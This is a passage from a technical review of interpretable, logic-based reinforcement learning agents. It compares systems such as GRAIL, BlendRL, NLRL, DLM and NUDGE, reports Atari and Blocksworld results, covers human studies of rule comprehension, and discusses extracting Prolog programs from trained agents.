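| GPT-4o's functions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's functions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the generic functions nor reward was enough on its own, but together they almost matched the expert. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as GRAIL, so the scores are no reason to prefer relations that stay close to their normal meaning. In Skiing, GRAIL improved on Claude's functions (−5,021 against −5,388) but did slightly worse than GPT-4o's (−5,253 against −5,171).

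The agent still depends on outside help for everything except the meaning of the relations. Language models write the rules and choose the predicates, and OCAtari reads object positions from the game's memory.

### Measuring whether a relation kept its meaning

Shindo and colleagues check the learned relations in three ways. The simplest is the alignment loss, which measures how far a network has moved from the generic function. In Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals as this loss rose. The generic "left of" ignores platforms, so the network had to move away from it to be useful. A high loss can mean either a helpful adjustment or a mistake.

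They also draw heatmaps, which show a relation's valuation for every position of the player. Because each network has only two inputs, one heatmap can show everything it has learned about a relation, which makes these networks much easier to inspect than the neurons of a neural logic machine. In Kangaroo, the learned "left of ladder" is high in a band along the ladder's platform. In Skiing, "left of flag" is high to the left of the flag and above it, where the player still has time to steer, a detail that isn't clear from the rule alone.

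The heatmaps also show mistakes. Some Kangaroo agents treated the player as left of a ladder on a different platform. Others gave "on ladder" a high value near the top of the screen, even for ladders lower down. Shindo and colleagues suggest that the large reward for reaching the top caused this. Such errors typically appeared when the penalty c was too small, and even agents with reasonable scores could make them. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye. Having people label a sample of positions, for example as "on the ladder" or not, would instead give each relation an accuracy score.

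The third check is how often the agent completes the game's main goal, which is reaching the joey in Kangaroo and rescuing all six divers in Seaquest. In the full version of Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return (8,155) but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return (4,706) but never completed a rescue, while GRAIL with GPT-4o averaged 1.05.

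BlendRL's reported weights for Seaquest may help explain why it completed no rescues. The neural policy gets a weight of 0.98 when an enemy is close by, while the logic policy gets 0.02 when a diver is visible and 0.02 when oxygen is low. If "close by" is true for almost any enemy, the neural policy is in control most of the time. The rules for collecting divers look sensible but have little influence on the agent.

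Shindo and colleagues say that GRAIL learned a wider "close by enemy" relation for Seaquest to allow for enemies that enter from the sides. But the first training stage has no enemies and the second freezes the relations, so it isn't clear when the agent could have learned this from play.

### Logic as a temporary teacher

In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) use logic only at the start of training. They first train separate networks, called options, for subtasks such as climbing. They then use hand-written rules to choose among the options and a gate to blend the result with a new neural policy, much as in BlendRL. After this pretraining, they discard the rules, options and gate, and the neural policy continues learning from reward alone.

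The purpose is to steer the agent away from easy points. In Kangaroo, for example, neural agents tend to stay in a corner and punch monkeys. The table compares scores with the share of runs that reached higher floors. C51 is a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of their average.

| Agent | Score | Reached floor 2 | Reached floor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% | 0% |
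| DQN | 14,822 | 0% | 0% |
| C51 | 13,854 | 0% | 0% |
| Rules and options only | 2,238 | 100% | 30% |
| PPO blended with rules and options | 5,351 | 100% | 50% |
| DQN after logical pretraining | 114,665 | 100% | 100% |
| C51 after logical pretraining | 8,193 | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary C51 agent scored higher than the pretrained one, although it never left the ground floor. Giving PPO the object list as an extra input didn't help it climb either, so the rules contributed something beyond information about the scene.

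After further training, the PPO agent scored 131,842 in Kangaroo and 216,793 in Donkey Kong, where ordinary PPO scored 4,536. The Donkey Kong result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 125,655. In Seaquest, pretraining lowered the scores of all three methods; PPO's score fell from 3,247 to 1,802. Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or options for this game may have been poor.

These scores can't be compared directly with BlendRL's because differences in the setup have a large effect. Ordinary PPO scored 14,592 in Kangaroo here but 790 in the BlendRL paper.

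The final agent has no logical part. People can still read the rules that guided its early training, but later training may have changed its behaviour, and the agent has no predicates to check. Its advantage is that it runs as fast as an ordinary network and doesn't need an object list.

### Guidance from human gaze

Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, train an agent to copy a human player rather than learn from reward. Their system, also named GRAIL but unrelated to the one above, uses recordings of one person's play that include where the person was looking.

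A neural network trained on labels from OCAtari turns the game image into valuations for atoms such as close(player, enemy). A second network predicts where a person would look. For each object in an atom, the system adds up the predicted gaze that falls on it, which gives a share between 0 and 1. It combines the atom's shares with a soft "or" and multiplies the atom's valuation by the result. Differentiable forward chaining then applies hand-written rules, and training adjusts the rule weights so that the agent's actions match the player's.

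| Game | With gaze | Same rules without gaze | Neural imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,308 | 2,519 | 306 |
| Seaquest | 502 | 454 | 139 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 24.6 | 29.7 |

Gaze helped a great deal in Asterix. In Seaquest, the gain of 47 points is smaller than its standard error of about 49 over the 50 test games, so it could be due to chance. The rules made a large difference in both games, even without gaze. The Asterix score is close to NUDGE's 6,259, which also came from rules supplied by a person.

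The step from atoms to actions is entirely logical, so people can read the rules and their weights directly. But the gaze step changes what the atoms mean. Suppose two enemies are equally near the player, and "close" has a valuation of 0.9 for both. The player's own figure attracts 20% of the gaze, one enemy 30% and the other 2%. The combined share is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 for the first enemy and 1 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.216 for the second. Multiplying by these shares lowers "close" to 0.40 and 0.19. "Close" therefore measures whether an enemy is both close and likely to attract attention, so an enemy that people tend to overlook would count as farther away than it is.

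The network that reads the image is another possible source of error. The training loss printed in the paper includes only true atoms, so a network that gave every atom a valuation of 1 would have a perfect loss. The code probably penalises false positives too, since an agent whose network did this could hardly play well. Prabhakar and colleagues evaluate the system by its game scores, which don't show how often an individual atom such as close(player, enemy) is correct.

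## The systems compared

The systems differ most in what training adjusts. This largely determines what a person has to supply before training and what they can read afterwards. Nearly all of the systems depend on input predicates that a person or a language model chose.

| System | What the weights are on | What a person supplies besides input predicates | What a person can read after training | Does the agent run the printed rules? | Hardest agent task with a readable policy |
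|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | Pairs of candidate clauses | Rule templates | Clauses | Only if one pair has nearly all the weight | None tested |
| NLRL | Single candidate clauses | Rule templates, state encoder, action decoder | Weighted clauses | Almost, but the printout omits low-weight clauses | Block tasks with seven blocks; broad aims in a car game |
| NLM | Inputs to neurons | Depth, breadth, curriculum | Only the names of inputs and outputs | There are no rules to print | None |
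| DLM | Predicates for each slot | Depth, breadth, number of conditions per rule | Logic program | Yes, once the program replaces the network | Sorting from reward; 50-block Blocksworld by copying a teacher |
| dNL-ILP | Every possible condition | Number of variables and rules, helper rules | Rules of any length | Nearly, if the weights end close to 0 or 1 | Stacking boxes seen in images |
| Neural DNF-MT | Every possible condition or its negation | Size of the rule layer | Rules without variables | Yes, after extraction | Corridor with three doors |
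| NUDGE | Clauses that a search selects | Valuation functions, object detector, limits on the search | Weighted rules | Yes, but the printout omits the code behind the predicates | Asterix and Freeway, with an expert's candidate rules |
| BlendRL and GRAIL | Clauses, plus an ordinary network | Object detector, prompts for a language model | Rules for part of the policy | Only in part | None with a fully readable policy |

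The more closely a system's weights correspond to whole rules, the more a person has to decide before training. NLRL needs templates for whole clauses, while an NLM needs none. A DLM is in between because its wiring fixes the form of each rule, but it learns the contents during training.

The behavior of a short policy often depends mostly on how its predicates are defined. Examples are the predicate for possible moves in the box-stacking task, which is defined by a hand-written rule, and "close by" in the Atari agents, whose meaning can change during training in GRAIL. Anyone checking such an agent has to check these definitions as well as the rules.

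Several logical agents also relied on another agent. DLMs learned Path and Blocksworld by imitating a teacher, Neural DNF-MT learned Taxi by copying an ordinary network, and NUDGE uses a neural agent to select its rules.

The label "interpretable" does not reflect these differences. For example, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists the NLM among eight works whose policies are first-order if-then rules, although nobody can print an NLM's rules.

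### Why the scores are hard to compare

Agents in different papers rarely face the same problem. NLRL's agents receive ready-made facts such as On and Top, while the agents in Blocksworld receive comparisons of coordinates. Atari agents with rules usually get a list of objects, and ordinary agents usually get the screen image. Even the same method can produce very different results, as ordinary PPO did on Kangaroo in two of the papers.

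Zimmer and colleagues' table of agent scores reports only the best seed, so it would not reveal unreliable training. Suppose one method learns a perfect policy in 40% of runs and another does so every time. With ten runs each, the less reliable method still has a 99% chance of producing at least one perfect policy, so a table of best seeds would almost always show a tie.

Most of the readable policies also come from small worlds where the input facts are complete and correct. Success with seven or 50 blocks shows that a rule generalises to more objects, but not what the agent would do if a camera missed a block or confused two.

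### Does readability cost performance?

Comparisons within one study are more informative. On Unstack, Stack, On and Sorting, readable DLMs scored at least as well as DLMs that kept mixing predicates. On Path, readable DLMs trained on reward did far worse than the mixing version, but a readable program trained to imitate a teacher matched the mixing version. So a good readable policy existed for Path, but training on reward did not find it.

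In Blackjack, the cost came from extraction, because rounding Neural DNF-MT's weights changed the policy.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several measurements, and small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), but not logic programs.

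Because testing human readers is expensive, Kohler and colleagues instead measured the time a policy takes to choose an action and its size in bytes. The time stands for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy. A deep tree can be large and still choose quickly, because each decision follows only one branch.

Before measuring, Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain Python with each arithmetic step written out, and ran the policies on the same type of processor. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same value even if one had many more parameters than another. They criticise an earlier study for comparing the speed of MLPs with that of first-order rules without first putting both in a common form.

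The policy type with the best combination of readability and score was a tree on Pong and an MLP on LunarLander. Only policies above a certain level of readability solved Pong. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without lowering their score. No small policy solved Seaquest, whose state contains 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. Across all the tasks, the size of the state was the best predictor of both readability and score.

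These measures would be unfair to lifted rules. A rule that checks every block contains a loop. Writing out that loop gives a much longer program for 50 blocks than for ten, although a person reads the same line in both cases. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with such loops would change size during an episode. The measures also don't detect misleading names. The DLM's HasFather program, for example, is short and fast but tests whether a person has a mother.

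### Do printed rules help people?

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested how well people understand logic programs. They gave 78 cognitive science students four short programs about family trees, written in the logic programming language Prolog. All the students had passed at least one Prolog course.

Each program defined a relation called only "p". Some students saw the input relations named "father" and "mother", and others saw them named "q1" and "q2". Half of the programs each student read used an invented predicate, "p1", for "parent". The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give p a meaningful name.

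| Meaning of p | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relation answered more questions correctly in every case. The gap was widest for "ancestor", the only recursive program. Five of the seven questions asked whether p was true of two particular people, so guessing on those alone would give about 2.5 points, slightly less than the 3.08 scored by students who misnamed it. Recognising a relation may make the questions easier, but students who are good at logic would probably do better at both tasks anyway.

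The invented predicate shortened the great-grandparent program from eight clauses to three. The evidence that this helped students understand the program was weak (p = 0.09) and came only from those who saw meaningless names and had to name the predicate after answering the questions. A shorter program is therefore not necessarily much easier to understand.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in chemistry. People couldn't work out the relation from examples, but they could apply the rule that the ILP system Metagol had learned. This meets Michie's standard for ultra-strong machine learning, because the rule improved people's performance.

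Learned rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players occupy cells on islands. Participants chose between two highlighted moves. Some studied only examples, and others also saw text and pictures based on rules an ILP system had learned.

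Ai and colleagues propose that rules help people only within a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rules can be and how much a person has to keep in mind while applying them. Compared with people who learned unaided, those given rules within the window played significantly better, and those given rules outside it played significantly worse.

Two ways of describing a forced win show why the effort of applying a rule matters. An earlier system, MIGO, learned to choose a move after which the opponent can't win at once and has no reply that prevents the player from winning next turn. To apply this rule, a person has to consider every reply. Ai and colleagues' system, MIPlain, had an extra predicate for counting pairs, where a pair is two marks in a line with the third square empty. It learned to choose a move that leaves the player with exactly two pairs and the opponent with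 none. A person can check this by looking at one board.

By this standard, NLRL's five clauses for Stack might help a reader, but Neural DNF-MT's 238 rules for Blackjack almost certainly wouldn't. Nobody appears to have run such a test on the agents in the comparison table.

### Extracting a program that replaces the agent

An alternative to building logic into a network is to train an ordinary agent and extract rules from it afterwards. Saulières counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable substitute to an existing agent. Half of the 34 use decision trees and only two use rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such method, which produces editable, tree-shaped programs that match the original agents.

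Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, instead extracts Prolog programs from agents trained with PPO. The method has three steps:

1. Record the agent's preferred action in every state it can reach, or in a sample of states if there are too many.
2. Build an ordered list of rules that reproduces these actions as far as possible. The agent follows the first rule whose conditions hold.
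3. Try adding, deleting or reordering rules, and keep a change only if it raises the expected return.

In the game KeyDoor, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The game has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate the expected return exactly. With fully trained teachers, six rules achieved the best possible return, 0.812, in all 15 runs. When Garrido-Merchán stopped the teachers' training early, the extracted programs averaged 0.603 and did worse than their teachers in ten of 15 runs. After the editing step, 14 programs reached 0.812 and the other reached 0.811.

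The edited programs agreed with these weaker teacher networks only about 71% of the time. The programs are better agents than the networks, so they don't explain what the networks do.

Agreement is also a poor guide to how well a program plays. A standard result limits the return lost by copying a teacher imperfectly to

2Rε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward or penalty for one step, ε is the rate of disagreement and γ is the discount factor. In KeyDoor, with R = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 990, although no return can exceed 1. The actual difference was 0.073, in the program's favour. Garrido-Merchán derives a tighter limit by measuring how much each disagreement matters. If two actions are equally good in some state, choosing a different one from the teacher costs nothing.

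### What carries over to larger grids

DoorKey is a similar game played on grids of several sizes. Garrido-Merchán trained the teachers and extracted the programs on 8-by-8 grids, then tested them on two other sizes. The table shows the average return over the middle half of 15 runs.

| Agent | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 (training) | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog program | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
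| Decision tree with relational features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Decision tree with coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |

The coordinate trees learned tests such as "the agent is in column 5 or higher", which mean something different on another grid. Trees with relational features transferred about as well as the Prolog programs, so the features matter more than the choice between a tree and a logic program. The neural teacher transferred too. One hand-written predicate finds the shortest path to an object, so a person had already solved the navigation part of the task.

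The printed DoorKey program has eight rules and a likely flaw. Under one rule, the agent tries to open the door if it faces the door and has the key. The next rule drops the key condition, which makes the previous rule unnecessary. If the rules are followed literally, an agent that faces the locked door without the key keeps trying to open it until time runs out, because the rule for fetching the key is further down the list. This may happen too rarely to affect the averages.

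Three KeyDoor programs had a related flaw that left the agent stuck beside the door. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the programs, identified the flaw and wrote four edits that brought all three to the optimum. The automatic search had needed 57 to 98 evaluations per program to reach it. This is good evidence that readable rules are easier to repair, although the reader was not a person.

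### Tasks without relations

Readable programs performed worse than the networks on control tasks whose input is a list of measurements. In CartPole, a nine-rule program agreed with the network in about 90% of states but scored only about 210, compared with the network's 490, because small errors built up over hundreds of steps. With about 34 rules, the score rose to 473. Decision trees beat the rule lists in all 15 runs. In LunarLander, a program with about 300 rules scored 155, compared with 221 for the network.

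Garrido-Merchán explains part of this drawback mathematically. Each condition compares one measurement with a threshold, so the rules can only approximate a slanted boundary between two actions with a staircase. If the program divides each of d measurements into B intervals, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the number of cells along the boundary grows as B^(d−1). With four measurements, halving the error takes about eight times as many cells.

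### Extracting rules that only describe the agent

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extract rules that describe an agent's behavior, while the agent itself still chooses the actions. They recorded what agents did in three tasks: driving a car through an intersection, fetching warehouse shelves with two robots, and playing a game in which two agents guard a target from a third. The ILP system ILASP then searched for the shortest rules that fit the records. In one warehouse rule, the robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

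Veronese and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of the agent's chosen actions that the rules also derive. In the warehouse, this share rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the best rules missed about 70% of the robots' decisions. The rules for loading a shelf became much more accurate during training and held up best in larger warehouses.

Even 30% may overstate how well the rules match the agent, because the measure ignores actions that the rules derive but the agent doesn't take. A rule that always derived "forward" would score 100% for that action. The warehouse predicates don't include the direction a robot faces. If "north" is a compass direction, the rules can't determine whether the robot should turn or go forward, which may explain part of the mismatch.

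Veronese and colleagues used the rules mainly to follow training and never ran them as a policy, so the rules have no return to compare with the agents'. The rules kept changing after the reward had levelled off, which suggests that the agents' behaviour was still changing. But the rules fit that behaviour so loosely that some of the change in them could have come from the rule learner.

### The case for each approach

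When logic is built into the agent, the rules a person reads can be the same rules the agent runs, so there is no separate network for them to misdescribe. For example, the returns of NLRL's cliff-walking agent were close to those predicted from its printed clauses. Training can also improve perception and rules together, as it did for the box-stacking agent. A DLM can invent intermediate predicates, whereas Garrido-Merchán's method can only combine those a person supplies.

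Extraction makes learning easier because the agent doesn't have to settle on discrete rules while it is still exploring. The rule learner then gets a correct answer for every recorded state instead of an occasional reward. If the rule learner produces a bad program, it can run again without retraining the agent.

The DLM's results on Path and Blocksworld are the closest to a direct test of learning rules from reward against extracting them from a trained agent. On these tasks, a DLM produced a good readable program only by copying a teacher. This favours extraction, but the extraction still used differentiable logic. Differentiable logic may therefore be more useful for turning a trained agent's decisions into rules than for learning hard tasks from reward.

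Extracting a program is much easier to justify when the program replaces the network, because people can then test, edit and run it without needing to know how the network worked. If the network stays in control and the rules fail to account for 70% of its decisions, reading the rules gives little reason to rely on the agent.
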